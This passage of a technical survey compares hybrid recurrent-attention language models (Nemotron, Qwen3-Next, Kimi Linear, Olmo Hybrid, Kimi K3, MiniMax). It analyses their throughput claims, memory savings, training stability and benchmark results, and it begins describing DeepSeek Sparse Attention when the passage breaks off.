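| Nemotron-H-8B | 8B, all active | 24 | 4 | 15 trillion | 8,192 in pretraining |
| Nemotron-H-56B | 56B, all active | 54 | 10 | 20 trillion | 8,192 in pretraining |
| Nemotron Nano 2, before compression | 12B, all active | 28 | 6 | 20 trillion | 128,000 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 30B, 3B | 23 | 6 | 25 trillion | 1 million |
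| Nemotron 3 Super | 120.6B, 12.7B | 40 | 8 | 25 trillion | 1 million |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 550B, 55B | 48 (inferred) | 12 (inferred) | 20 trillion | 1 million |

Ultra's Mamba-2 and attention layer counts are inferred. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) gives 108 layers, 48 of them with experts. If the model pairs each expert layer with a Mamba-2 layer, as Super does, the remaining 12 are attention layers.

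By these figures, the share of attention layers has grown. Nemotron-H-8B had six Mamba-2 layers for each attention layer, while Super has five and Nano and Ultra have about four. But each attention layer now stores much less in the cache, because NVIDIA reduced the number of key-value heads per layer from eight in Nemotron-H to two in Super and Ultra. Ultra's cache holds about 6,100 numbers per token, compared with about 20,500 for Nemotron-H-56B, which has a tenth as many parameters. At one byte per number, Ultra's cache for a million tokens takes about 6 GB.

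Ultra's training diverged twice, with a sudden rise in prediction error. NVIDIA traced the first case, at about 8 trillion tokens, to rounding in part of the gradient calculation, and fixed it by returning to higher precision. It never found the cause of the second, at about 16 trillion. It resumed from a copy of the model saved at 15 trillion tokens, began lowering the learning rate early and ended training at 20 trillion. The report describes increasingly uneven use of the experts and growing internal values in the early layers, but neither proved to be the cause, so it is unclear whether the Mamba-2 layers contributed to the second divergence.

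The report calls Ultra's accuracy "on-par" with other open models, which overstates some of its results. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, Ultra scored 70.7 percent, the lowest of the seven models compared. On RULER at a million tokens, it scored 94.7 percent, the highest of the four models with a score. It came sixth of seven on AA-LCR, which requires reasoning over long documents. These two long-context results resemble those of the earlier study, where the hybrid was good at retrieval but weaker on questions about several documents. But the models compared here also differ in training, so the architecture may not be the reason.

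### Where the speed comes from

NVIDIA uses shorter inputs and longer outputs in its comparisons for the newer models than it did for Nemotron-H, which suits the newer models' intended use in reasoning and agents.

| Model | Rival | Recurrent layers in rival | Input and output tokens | Throughput relative to rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Nano | Qwen3-30B-A3B | No | 8,000 and 16,000 | 3.3× |
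| Nemotron 3 Super | GPT-OSS-120B | No | 8,000 and 64,000 | Up to 2.2× |
| Nemotron 3 Super | Qwen3.5-122B | Yes | 8,000 and 64,000 | Up to 7.5× |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | GLM-5.1 | No | 8,000 and 64,000 | 5.9× |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Kimi-K2.6 | No | 8,000 and 64,000 | 4.8× |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Qwen3.5-397B | Yes | 8,000 and 64,000 | 1.6× |

The largest figure, 7.5, comes from a comparison with Qwen3.5-122B, which is also a hybrid, so it doesn't measure the advantage of recurrent layers over attention. Much of the difference probably comes from numerical precision, because NVIDIA ran Qwen3.5-122B with 16-bit numbers (BF16).

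NVIDIA's NVFP4 format stores each number in four bits and adds a shared scale for each block of 16. Numbers with fewer bits take less time to read from memory, and recent NVIDIA chips can also multiply them faster. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports that NVFP4 gave Super's successor, which is the same size, 2.43 times the throughput it had in BF16. If Super gained as much from NVFP4, its 7.5-fold lead would fall to about threefold at equal precision. This estimate is rough because the two tests used different workloads.

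Training in low precision is cheaper, but the speed of the finished model depends on the precision in which the operator runs it. NVIDIA trained Nano in BF16, and Super and Ultra mostly in NVFP4. Training Ultra this way raised its prediction error by less than 0.4 percent on average. NVIDIA then compressed the finished Ultra, storing most experts in four bits, the Mamba-2 layers' weights in eight, and their states in 16 with stochastic rounding. A version that also stored the Mamba-2 weights in four bits scored 62.3 percent on AA-LCR instead of 64.7, but showed no clear change on the other tests.

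Super and Ultra also use multi-token prediction, a form of speculative decoding in which a small additional part of the model, rather than a separate draft model, proposes upcoming tokens. Proposing five tokens at a time made Ultra 1.46 times as fast when it generated text for reinforcement learning. But proposing too many tokens can slow the model on a busy server, as Liou and colleagues found in tests of Super.

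Elango and colleagues at NVIDIA introduced LatentMoE in 2026, and Kimi K3 also uses it. It mainly improves accuracy. The layer compresses each token's vector before sending it to the experts. In Super, the vector shrinks from 4,096 numbers to 1,024, so each expert needs a quarter of the weights and the GPUs exchange a quarter as much data per expert. NVIDIA can then use four times as many experts and send each token to four times as many of them. This makes the model more accurate with about the same amount of computation and data transfer, so LatentMoE explains little of the difference in speed between models of a given size.

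The Ultra comparisons are more informative about the Mamba-2 layers, because every model ran in NVFP4 on the same type of chip. Ultra's lead was about five- or sixfold over GLM-5.1 and Kimi-K2.6, which have no recurrent layers, but only 1.6-fold over the Qwen model, which is a hybrid. This is what one would expect if recurrent layers matter a great deal, but it is not conclusive, because GLM-5.1 and Kimi-K2.6 also have more total parameters than Ultra, and the Qwen model has fewer. NVIDIA also used its own serving software for Ultra and vLLM for the others, and used speculative decoding only for models that offered it.

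A rough calculation suggests that the Mamba-2 layers alone don't explain a sixfold lead on this workload. Halfway through its answer, a request has about 40,000 tokens of history. If Ultra has 12 attention layers and stores their keys and values in one byte per number, it reads about 246 MB of cache to generate the next token. Its 48 Mamba-2 layers read and write another 403 MB of state. The same kind of attention in all 60 layers would read 1.23 GB, so the Mamba-2 layers cut this traffic roughly in half. At a million tokens, they would cut it by almost 80 percent. They would also matter more against a transformer with a larger cache. The calculation leaves out the model's weights and communication between GPUs.

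### NVIDIA's interest, and what comes next

NVIDIA ran all of these throughput comparisons itself, and it has a commercial reason to publish good results because it sells the chips that these free models run on. Formats such as NVFP4 also encourage users to buy its newest chips. Martindale (2026), in *Nvidia debuts new AI models at GTC Washington*, links the latest releases to falling GPU rental prices in Asia and to NVIDIA's wish for customers to run models locally. Liou and colleagues' timings of Super are a useful check because they show how much time a busy server spends on the recurrent layers, which the headline figures don't show separately.

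Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning, released in October 2026, start from the weights of Nemotron 3 Super and Nano, keep the mix of Mamba-2 and attention, and learn from the next larger model in the family over another trillion tokens. The new Super solves 51.8 percent of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, more than Ultra, with less than a quarter of Ultra's active parameters. Since the architecture barely changed, most of the improvement over the previous Super must come from training.

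Its training also shows that a hybrid can easily lose its ability to use long texts. After NVIDIA trained the model on software engineering with contexts of 256,000 tokens, it scored 33.5 on RULER at a million tokens. Another 9 billion tokens of training raised the score to 81.0. The Mamba-2 and attention layers were the same before and after, so a low score on long texts is not necessarily caused by the design.

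*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* reports that the new Super has 2.34 times the throughput of Qwen3.5-122B in a simulated 20-turn agent session, with each user receiving at least 50 tokens per second. The reported ratio for the previous Super against the same Qwen model was 7.5. The two figures come from different models and conditions, but they show that a single speed ratio is weak evidence about an architecture.

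Nemotron 3.5 Bolt, a small model for voice assistants and game characters, is not a Mamba-Transformer hybrid of this kind, because NVIDIA (2026) built it on Google's Gemma 4. On December 1, 2026, NVIDIA announced Nemotron 4, whose first model, Nemotron 4 Super, is due in early 2027. The company promises that "a new architecture" will generate tokens "5x faster", but it names no rival for the comparison and does not say whether the architecture keeps the Mamba-2 layers.

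## Gated delta hybrids from Qwen3-Next to Kimi K3

Alibaba and Moonshot build their hybrids with recurrent layers that combine the delta rule with decay (Gated DeltaNet or KDA), rather than with Mamba-2 layers. Two groups have compared such hybrids with attention-only models given nearly the same training: Moonshot at 48 billion parameters and the Allen Institute for AI at 7 billion. Both hybrids did slightly better on average. Kimi K3 is 58 times as large as Moonshot's test model and has no attention-only counterpart, so its results show that a hybrid can compete at that size but not how much the recurrent layers contribute.

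### Why Alibaba chose Gated DeltaNet

Qwen3-Next appeared in September 2025. In the announcement, Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3-Next*, the developers say they chose the design because Gated DeltaNet learned from the prompt better than Mamba-2 or attention over a window of recent tokens, and because a 3:1 mix of Gated DeltaNet and full attention layers consistently beat models with only one kind of layer. They published no numbers for either comparison.

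The training compute figures they did publish provide little evidence about the choice. Alibaba trained Qwen3-Next on 15 trillion tokens, a sample of the 36 trillion used for Qwen3, and needed 9.3 percent of the compute used for Qwen3-32B. Training compute is roughly proportional to active parameters multiplied by tokens, which would put Qwen3-Next at only about 4 percent. Its fewer active parameters and training tokens therefore more than explain the saving.

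Qwen3-30B-A3B is a closer comparison because it also has about 3 billion active parameters. Training Qwen3-Next took just under 80 percent as many GPU hours. If the older model was trained on all 36 trillion tokens, Qwen3-Next was trained on 42 percent as many and may have needed almost twice as much GPU time per token. A likely reason is that its larger set of experts has to be spread over more GPUs.

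At 4,000 tokens, Qwen3-Next processed prompts almost seven times as fast as Qwen3-32B and generated text almost four times as fast. The KV cache is still small at that length, so most of the speedup must come from using fewer parameters per token. Beyond 32,000 tokens, Qwen3-Next was more than ten times as fast at both, and the recurrent layers probably account for much of the increase.

On RULER, the instruction-trained Qwen3-Next beat Qwen3-235B-A22B at lengths up to 256,000 tokens. This is impressive because the larger model has about seven times as many active parameters and uses attention in every layer. Alibaba Cloud says the result proves the strength of the hybrid design for long texts, but the two models were also trained differently, and training can change RULER scores greatly, as it did for NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super.

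Alibaba announced that it would refine the design for Qwen3.5. The Qwen3.5 models with 0.8, 4 and 122 billion parameters all keep the 3:1 mix. The ratio evidently works across a wide range of sizes, but without attention-only versions to compare against, nobody outside Alibaba can tell whether it reduces accuracy.

### Kimi Linear against full attention

Moonshot published the missing comparison in October 2025. Zhang and colleagues trained three models, each with 48 billion parameters (3 billion active), on the same 1.4 trillion tokens. The first used MLA in every layer. The second replaced three of every four MLA layers with Gated DeltaNet, and the third, Kimi Linear, replaced them with KDA. The averages over the tests after pretraining and instruction training are calculated from the individual scores.

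| Test | MLA only | Gated DeltaNet hybrid | Kimi Linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 14 tests after pretraining | 68.1 | 68.6 | 69.7 |
| MMLU-Pro, after pretraining | 47.2 | 47.9 | 51.0 |
| GSM8K, after pretraining | 83.7 | 81.7 | 83.9 |
| Average of 12 tests after instruction training | 52.8 | 53.1 | 53.9 |
| Average of 8 long-text tests | 52.2 | 51.2 | 54.5 |
| RULER at 128,000 tokens | 81.3 | 80.5 | 84.3 |
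| Frames | 60.5 | 58.7 | 58.8 |

The abstract's claim of a "sizeable margin across all evaluated tasks" overstates these results. Kimi Linear beat the MLA model on 13 of the 14 tests after pretraining and tied on the other, but many of the margins were under one point. After instruction training it won 10 of 12 tests, but only five of eight on long texts. The MLA model won the other three, which were LongBench v2, Frames and one of three programming tests. Frames questions require combining information from several documents. NVIDIA's early hybrid also trailed its transformer on this kind of task, though Kimi Linear trailed by only 1.7 points on Frames.

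Zhang and colleagues also call Kimi Linear the first hybrid of its kind to outperform full attention under fair comparisons. In 2024, NVIDIA's 8-billion-parameter hybrid had already beaten a transformer trained on the same data, but that study did not cover reinforcement learning. In Moonshot's reinforcement learning comparison, Kimi Linear and the full-attention model trained on the same mathematics problems. Kimi Linear's accuracy rose faster on those problems and improved more on separate test problems.

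Much of Kimi Linear's advantage on long texts depends on leaving position encoding out of its attention layers and relying on KDA to supply word order. With rotary encoding restored, the model did about as well on short texts, but its long-text average fell from 54.5 to 51.8, slightly below the MLA model's 52.2. Zhang and colleagues suspect that rotary encoding makes the attention layers focus too much on nearby words. The gain is still a benefit of the hybrid design, because the recurrent layers make it possible to leave out the encoding, but it does not show that KDA stores long texts better.

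The savings are much larger than the differences in accuracy. Kimi Linear uses attention in only seven of its 27 layers, which cuts the KV cache by up to 75 percent. Prefill took about as long as with full attention at 4,000 to 16,000 tokens, but was 2.3 times as fast at 512,000 tokens and 2.9 times as fast at a million. Decoding was up to six times as fast at a million tokens. Reading a quarter as much cache explains at most a fourfold gain, but the smaller cache also leaves room to process more requests at once, and these share each read of the model's weights.

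### How sensitive the result is

Moonshot chose its ratio by training versions of a smaller model, with 16 layers and 653 million active parameters, using the same compute for each. The table shows perplexity on the training data and on high-quality text from other sources.

| KDA to MLA | MLA layers | Training perplexity | Validation perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLA only | 16 | 9.45 | 5.77 |
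| 1:1 | 8 | 9.29 | 5.66 |
| 3:1 | 4 | 9.23 | 5.65 |
| 7:1 | 2 | 9.23 | 5.70 |
| 15:1 | 1 | 9.34 | 5.82 |

The results for 1:1 and 3:1 are practically equal, so the choice between them was based on efficiency. At 7:1 the model fits its training data just as well but does worse on text it hasn't seen. These models were trained on texts of 4,096 tokens, so the experiment does not show which ratio is best for retrieval from much longer texts.

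The choice of gate function mattered as much as the ratio. KDA multiplies its output by a gate, which Moonshot computes with a sigmoid. Replacing the sigmoid with swish, the function in the original Gated DeltaNet, raised validation perplexity to 5.81, which is worse than the full-attention model without any KDA layers.

Zhang and colleagues then trained MLA models and 3:1 hybrids at five sizes, from 653 million to 1.7 billion active parameters. Based on the fitted curves, the hybrids reached the same loss with about 14 percent less training compute, or about 1.16 times the compute efficiency. The researchers tuned the training settings for the MLA models and reused them for the hybrids, so the comparison, if anything, favored MLA.

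It is less clear whether the advantage lasts with more data. The five pairs were trained on only about 60 to 75 tokens per active parameter, and the main comparison used about 470. The released version of Kimi Linear used about 1,900, but it has no MLA counterpart with the same training. NVIDIA's Nemotron-H, also trained on about 1,900 tokens per parameter, performed almost exactly as well as its matching transformer. It used Mamba-2, so this result may not hold for KDA.

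Work outside Moonshot supports its choice of KDA over Gated DeltaNet. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a model that also has three KDA layers for each attention layer. In tests with 5 to 15 billion parameters, its developers found that switching from Gated DeltaNet to KDA lowered the loss by about 0.02 and raised mathematics scores by 2 to 6 percentage points. That reduction in loss is about as large as the gap between MLA only and 3:1 in Moonshot's table, which corresponds to a loss difference of 0.021. The two figures come from different texts, but they suggest that the choice of recurrent layer can matter as much as whether to use one at all. NVIDIA's researchers, however, found no consistent advantage for KDA in their smaller models without attention.

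### Olmo Hybrid against Olmo 3

Merrill and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI started from Olmo 3 7B, a transformer in which three of every four layers can attend only to the last 4,096 tokens. They replaced those layers with Gated DeltaNet layers, in which they allowed negative eigenvalues, and kept the full-attention layers. Both models have the same share of full attention, so the comparison is between recurrent layers and sliding-window attention.

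Olmo Hybrid has 30 heads, down from 32 in Olmo 3, and narrower keys, to keep the two models about the same size. Olmo Hybrid has 7.0 billion parameters and Olmo 3 has 6.8 billion. They trained at similar speeds, both on up to 6 trillion tokens.

Olmo Hybrid matched Olmo 3's loss on web text with 35 percent fewer tokens and its MMLU score with 49 percent fewer. The first figure is an efficiency gain of about 1.5 times, much more than Moonshot's 1.16. But Moonshot compared models along a fitted curve, each trained on an amount of data suited to its size, while the Olmo figure comes from a single long training run. Loss falls slowly late in such a run, so even a small improvement in loss is equivalent to a large saving in tokens.

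The benchmark results were mixed after pretraining. They improved after mid-training, a shorter stage on selected data with more mathematics, code and questions.

| Test | Olmo 3, pretraining | Hybrid, pretraining | Olmo 3, mid-training | Hybrid, mid-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 23.3 | 27.0 | 59.8 | 61.2 |
| Code | 19.6 | 17.1 | 32.1 | 32.9 |
| Science, multiple choice | 64.0 | 67.4 | 67.3 | 70.9 |
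| Other subjects, multiple choice | 71.9 | 75.5 | 78.2 | 81.3 |
| General questions | 68.5 | 66.8 | 71.3 | 73.6 |
| LBPP, programming | 6.3 | 2.9 | 17.8 | 17.7 |
| MMLU-Pro | 31.2 | 35.7 | 36.6 | 43.1 |

The most consistent gains are on multiple-choice questions. The results after pretraining allow a fairer comparison of the architectures, because mid-training differed between the two models. For the hybrid, Merrill and colleagues used the data mix of the larger Olmo 3 32B, doubled the batch size and merged the results of two runs, so some of the improvement in that stage may come from these changes. In mathematics, mid-training raised both models' scores by more than 30 points, while the gap between the architectures never exceeded 4 points.

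Position encoding again made a large difference on long texts. When the researchers extended both models with YaRN, which rescales the rotary encoding for longer inputs, the hybrid scored 76.9 on RULER at 64,000 tokens and Olmo 3 scored 70.9. When they instead removed the hybrid's position encoding, its score rose to 85.0. More than half of the reported 14.1-point gain comes from this removal, which they did not report trying on Olmo 3. At 4,000 tokens, the hybrid scored about three points lower than Olmo 3 with either method.

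Replacing windowed attention saves much less memory than replacing full attention. With eight key-value heads and 32,000 tokens, a full-attention layer needs 128 MiB, a windowed layer 16 MiB and a Gated DeltaNet layer about 1 MiB. A group of four layers, one of which uses full attention, therefore needs 176 MiB in the Olmo 3 pattern and 131 MiB in the hybrid, a saving of about a quarter. The percentage saved shrinks as texts get longer, because the full-attention layer needs more and more memory. For a developer who already uses windowed attention, better accuracy would be a stronger reason to switch than memory.

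### Trouble in later training

The tools for training models after pretraining were developed around transformers. Alibaba Cloud writes that combining hybrid attention with very sparse experts had long made reinforcement learning unstable and inefficient. It says that Qwen3-Next solved these problems but doesn't explain how.

Zhang and colleagues describe in more detail one source of instability in reinforcement learning, where one program generates the model's answers and another updates its weights. If the programs round numbers differently, they assign slightly different probabilities to the same answer, and the update no longer matches the model that generated the answer. Moonshot limited how much answers on which the programs disagreed could influence the update, and adjusted the batch size and the penalty for drifting from the earlier model during training. A recurrent state could make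 such mismatches worse because its rounding errors carry forward, though Zhang and colleagues do not attribute the mismatches to KDA.

Merrill and colleagues reused the Olmo 3 recipe for this stage of Olmo Hybrid and call the stage a proof of concept. Extending the context lowered the hybrid's mathematics score from 61.2 to 55.1, but Olmo 3 lost almost as much, so the recurrent layers were probably not the cause.

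### Kimi K3's design

Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026. Raschka describes it as essentially a scaled-up production version of Kimi Linear. The table compares K3 with Kimi Linear and with Kimi K2, Moonshot's earlier large model, which has MLA in every layer.

| | Kimi Linear | Kimi K2 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 48 billion | 1.04 trillion | 2.78 trillion |
| Active parameters | 3 billion | 32.6 billion | 104.2 billion |
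| KDA layers | 20 | 0 | 69 |
| MLA layers | 7 | all | 24 |
| Selected experts | 8 of 256 | 8 of 384 | 16 of 896 |
| Context length | 1 million | 128,000 | 1 million |

Kimi K3 uses attention in every fourth layer and in the last layer, so its final two layers both use attention. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis*, by Chen and colleagues, examined seven models from 2026 and found that the median share of attention layers was also a quarter. This is weaker evidence for the ratio than seven independent experiments would be, because developers copy each other's published designs.

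K3 has no explicit position encoding. According to Raschka, it is the first frontier model known to work this way. Its MLA layers are gated, meaning that each multiplies its attention output by learned values that depend on the token. Alibaba uses a similar gate in Qwen3-Next and found that it prevents two common problems in attention layers: a large share of the attention weight going to a few uninformative tokens, and extremely large activations.

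Moonshot could have made the remaining attention layers more efficient too. According to *Kimi K3, The Manos, The Mythos, The Legendos* (Chen, Choudhari and colleagues, 2026), an article for the research firm SemiAnalysis, a Moonshot researcher said the company kept MLA because it had not found a better design and did not want to change too many parts of the architecture at once.

It did change how layers pass information to each other. In an ordinary transformer or hybrid, each layer receives the plain sum of everything the earlier layers have added. By layer 80, one useful result is mixed with the outputs of 79 layers. Attention residuals let each layer weight the earlier outputs instead. K3 groups its layers into eight blocks of about 12 and computes the input to layer l as

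$$h_l=\sum_i a_{l,i}\,b_i,\qquad a_{l,i}=\frac{\exp(w_l^{\top}k_i)}{\sum_j\exp(w_l^{\top}k_j)}$$

Here b_0 is the token's initial vector, each later b_i is the combined output of one block, k_i is the key derived from b_i, and w_l is a vector the model learns for layer l. The sum includes the finished blocks and the current block's output so far. If an attention layer in the second block has retrieved a name that layer 80 needs, layer 80 can give that block most of the weight.

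For each token, this mechanism searches across layers rather than across the text, so it neither replaces the MLA layers nor adds to the KV cache. Raschka notes that it adds about 4 percent overhead to training and about 2 percent to inference.

### How well K3 performs

Moonshot's model card compares K3 at its highest reasoning effort with five other models. The table shows its results against the two strongest.

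| Test | What it measures | Kimi K3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-LCR | Reasoning over long documents | 74.7 | 70.0 | 73.7 |
| BrowseComp | Finding obscure facts online | 91.2 | 88.0 | 90.4 |
| SWE-Marathon | Long software projects | 42.0 | 35.0 | 39.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Work on a command line | 88.3 | 88.0 | 88.8 |
| FrontierSWE | Difficult software engineering | 81.2 | 86.6 | 71.3 |
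| OSWorld 2.0 | Operating a computer | 58.3 | 66.1 | 62.6 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | Expert-level questions | 43.5 | 53.3 | 44.5 |
| CritPt | Research-level physics | 23.4 | 28.6 | 32.3 |

K3 does best on tasks that involve long documents or many steps, and worst on difficult science questions. It had the highest score of the six models in Moonshot's comparison on AA-LCR, which tests reasoning over long documents. Hybrids in general are therefore not weak at this kind of reasoning, although Nemotron 3 Ultra came sixth of seven on the same test.

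Some of the leads are less certain than they look. On SWE-Marathon, Claude Fable 5 triggered a fallback on 35 percent of the tasks, which may have lowered its score. Moonshot also ran a version of that test adjusted for different GPUs, and the models used different agent software.

The BrowseComp score comes from a setup that compresses the agent's history once it reaches 300,000 tokens. With the full million-token window and no compression, K3 scored 90.4. The model can evidently work with a very long history, but on this test it did at least as well with a shortened one. None of the tests on the model card separately measures retrieval at close to a million tokens, where the 69 layers with fixed-size memory would matter most.

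Moonshot said in its launch post on the Kimi website that K3's overall performance still trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The tester Artificial Analysis also ranked K3 below both in July, according to Codepointer, giving it 57.1 points on its index, compared with 59.9 for Claude Fable 5 and 58.9 for GPT-5.6 Sol. GLM-5.2, the next-highest open-weight model, scored 51.1. The developers of all these models have since released stronger ones, and Moonshot's successor to K3, K3.1 Pro, replaces MLA with sparse attention.

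### What the 2.5-fold gain includes

Moonshot reports that K3 improved "overall scaling efficiency" by about 2.5 times over K2. In its statement on the release of the weights, Moonshot defines this as intelligence per unit of compute when model size and data are in the best proportion. If the figure is right, K2's recipe would need about 2.5 times as much training compute to produce an equally good model.

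The abstract of K3's technical report credits the gain to KDA, attention residuals, the new expert layers, and better training methods and data, all together. Two of these have separate estimates. Kimi Linear's experiments put the advantage of a KDA hybrid over full MLA at 1.16 times, and Chen and colleagues at SemiAnalysis report 1.25 times for attention residuals. If the gains are independent, they multiply:

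$$1.16\times1.25\approx1.45,\qquad \frac{2.5}{1.45}\approx1.7$$

The remaining factor of about 1.7 would come from the experts, the training methods and the data. By this estimate, K3 without its recurrent layers would still have been about 2.2 times as efficient as K2. Even if the hybrid layers contributed as much as Olmo Hybrid's token saving suggests, the other changes would account for a factor of about 1.6.

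These figures are rough. Moonshot measured the 1.16 on models with at most 1.7 billion active parameters, and the advantage could be larger or smaller at 104 billion. K3 also uses a modified version of KDA. Some improvements may overlap, for example if better data and a better architecture help with the same examples.

The experts' contribution is also hard to isolate. K3 selects one in 56 of its experts for each token, a modest change from one in 48 in K2. K3's experts work on vectors of half the usual width, which let Moonshot include many more of them. But K3 as a whole is slightly less sparse than K2, since it uses about 3.7 percent of its parameters for each token, compared with 3.1 percent for K2.

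K3's benchmark scores reflect its size as well as its efficiency. K3 activates more than three times as many parameters per token as K2, so it would likely score higher even if the design were unchanged.

The 2.5-fold figure measures training compute, so it also leaves out the main reason for using recurrent layers, which is to save memory and speed up decoding. The 74 percent reduction in memory at a million tokens, and the faster decoding that comes with it, would remain even if KDA added nothing to training efficiency.

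## Full attention's return and the turn to sparse attention

The Chinese company MiniMax released a hybrid with 456 billion parameters in January 2025, a year and a half before Kimi K3. Later that year it went back to full attention for its M2 model because larger hybrids were worse at multi-step reasoning, which its earlier tests had not shown. Its M3 model, released in June 2026, uses sparse attention, which stores every token but reads only some of them. Other companies now combine sparse attention with recurrent layers, including Moonshot in K3's successor.

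### Seven linear layers to one

*MiniMax-01* (2025) describes an 80-layer model with 70 lightning attention layers and ten full attention layers. Lightning attention, a recurrent layer with fixed decay, computes outputs in blocks, much as Mamba-2 does. Each token uses 45.9 billion of the model's parameters.

MiniMax wanted to process more than a million tokens on one machine with eight GPUs and 640 GB of memory. At one byte per parameter, the model's weights take 456 GB, which leaves 184 GB. Each full-attention layer has eight key-value heads of width 128, so at 2 bytes per number, its ten full-attention layers need about 41 GB of cache for a million tokens. Full attention in all 80 layers would need 328 GB, which would not fit.

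MiniMax tested the design on models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Models with only lightning attention matched full-attention models on most tasks but were poor at finding a single item hidden in a long text. Hybrids with full attention in every eighth layer found such items at least as well as the full-attention models. MiniMax also compared this hybrid design with one that used a sliding window of up to 1,024 tokens in place of lightning attention. At 3 billion parameters, the lightning hybrid scored 98.0 percent at finding hidden items, while the best sliding-window model scored 57.9 percent.

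A larger experiment compared two models with 28 billion parameters (5 billion active), each trained on a trillion tokens.

| Test | Full attention | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| BBH, varied reasoning tasks | 28.2 | 32.2 |
| DROP, reading and arithmetic | 27.4 | 29.0 |
| MMLU, knowledge | 49.3 | 49.5 |
| CMMLU, knowledge in Chinese | 47.3 | 46.0 |
| MATH, competition problems | 4.6 | 6.8 |
| GSM8K, word problems | 18.8 | 18.5 |
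| ARC-Challenge, science | 46.4 | 47.4 |
| WinoGrande, common sense | 65.6 | 67.5 |

The hybrid scored higher on six of the eight tests. But both models solved less than 7 percent of the competition problems and less than 20 percent of the word problems, so the experiment could hardly have revealed a weakness in long chains of reasoning.

MiniMax's curves for how prediction error falls with training compute C contain a faint warning:

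$$L_{\text{full}}=3.71\,C^{-0.0798},\qquad L_{\text{hybrid}}=3.48\,C^{-0.0763}$$

The hybrid starts with a lower loss, but full attention improves slightly faster with more compute. On these curves, the hybrid's lead shrinks by about 2.4 percent of the loss for every thousandfold increase in compute. The two exponents are so close that the difference may be noise.

The paper's theoretical explanation for the hybrid's good retrieval is not convincing. The paper argues that a lightning layer has more capacity than softmax attention because the layer's state contains more numbers than the running average softmax attention keeps while going through the text. This comparison leaves out the KV cache, which holds the text that softmax attention goes through.

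### Why M2 went back

M2, released in October 2025, has 229.9 billion parameters, 9.8 billion of them active, and uses full attention in all 62 layers, according to VentureBeat's *MiniMax teases upcoming M3 model with new sparse attention mechanism*. Haohai Sun, who led M2's pretraining, explained the choice of full attention in the post *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* (MiniMax, 2025).

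While developing its hybrid, MiniMax relied on tests such as MMLU, BBH, MATH and LongBench, on which the hybrid looked as good as full attention. At a larger scale, the hybrid showed "clear deficits in complex, multi-hop reasoning tasks", in which each step depends on the result of the one before. The post gives no scores or model sizes, so outsiders cannot judge the size of the deficits.

MiniMax then developed a substitute measure for this weakness and improved the hybrid until it seemed to match full attention. It did not know whether the measure would still predict real performance in an even larger model, or whether the hybrid had other, untested weaknesses. Finding out would have been expensive, because harder tasks need much more compute to give a statistically clear result, and a result obtained with one mix of training data may not hold for the next. The decision to return to full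 attention was therefore partly about risk, since a company that trains one flagship model at a time may reasonably accept higher memory use to avoid a loss in quality that it cannot predict.

The second group of reasons concerned software. In theory, linear attention needs less compute than full attention once a sequence reaches a few thousand tokens. In practice, many linear layers spend so much time moving data that much of the GPU's computing power goes unused, even during training. MiniMax named three problems with serving such models, all of which it considered solvable: storing the recurrent state in low precision, reusing computation from the start of a prompt, and speculative decoding. It had also run into serious precision problems during reinforcement learning of M1, its reasoning model with lightning attention.

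MiniMax also tried to convert a full-attention model to sliding windows through further pretraining. It tested windows in some layers and in some heads within each layer, but in both cases the model got noticeably worse as texts grew longer. The company attributes this to the heads that retrieve information from far back in the text, which form early in pretraining and hardly change afterward. Keeping full attention in those heads would help, but MiniMax found it nearly impossible to identify them all. FlashMorph, the method described earlier for choosing which layers keep attention, addresses a similar problem in much smaller models.

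### How far the objection applies to newer hybrids

In the post, MiniMax said it was still working on efficient attention and expected its benefits to grow as texts got longer. Many readers nevertheless took the post as proof that efficient attention had failed. The hybrid-model developer tscholak (2025) replied in *Trouble in LA LA Land* that MiniMax had not said this. Later hybrids also differ from MiniMax-01 in their software, layer ratio and recurrent layers.

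The software objection is much weaker now that all three serving problems have working solutions, described in the section on serving costs. However, vLLM still had prompt reuse off by default when K3 launched.

The difference in ratio probably matters too. MiniMax-01 has seven recurrent layers for each attention layer, while Wang and colleagues recommend between three and six, and Moonshot and Alibaba use three. However, *MiniMax-01* reports that deeper models need a smaller share of attention layers than shallow ones, which suggests that the number of attention layers also matters. MiniMax-01 has ten and K3 has 24.

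The recurrent layer's contribution is harder to determine. Lightning attention lacks the learned forgetting and the corrections of Gated DeltaNet and KDA, but the studies described earlier disagree about whether fixed decay harms recall in hybrids. MiniMax had tried HGRN-2, whose decay depends on the input, in billion-parameter hybrids and found that lightning attention did better overall. It did not report a test with a delta-rule layer.

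Tests by the Chinese company Z.ai for its GLM-5 model suggest that the delta rule does not remove the problem. Versions with Gated DeltaNet did worse at retrieving fine details, while DeepSeek Sparse Attention caused no loss, according to *Inside GLM-5*, a secondary summary by BestHub. *GLM-5* (2026) reports that Z.ai then adopted sparse attention to reduce the cost of training and inference.

By contrast, Moonshot's results for Kimi Linear and K3 make a large deficit at a 3:1 ratio unlikely. They do not settle MiniMax's worry about undetected losses, because Kimi Linear was a little worse at combining several documents and K3 has no full-attention counterpart.

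### How DeepSeek Sparse Attention selects tokens

Most attention weight usually falls on a small part of a long text. Sparse attention tries to find that part cheaply and skip the rest. The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced the best-known version, DeepSeek Sparse Attention (DSA), in its V3.2 model. It adds a small scoring mechanism, the lightning indexer, which despite its name has nothing to do with lightning attention. For each new token, a DSA layer takes four steps:

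1. It stores the token's usual key and value (in compressed form if the layer uses MLA), plus one short indexer key.
2. It computes several short indexer queries and compares them with the indexer keys of all earlier tokens, which gives each of those tokens a score.
3. It selects the tokens with the highest scores, up to a fixed number such as 2,048.
4. It runs ordinary softmax attention on the selected tokens only.

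Leaving out a scaling constant that does not affect the ranking, the score of an earlier token s for the current token t is

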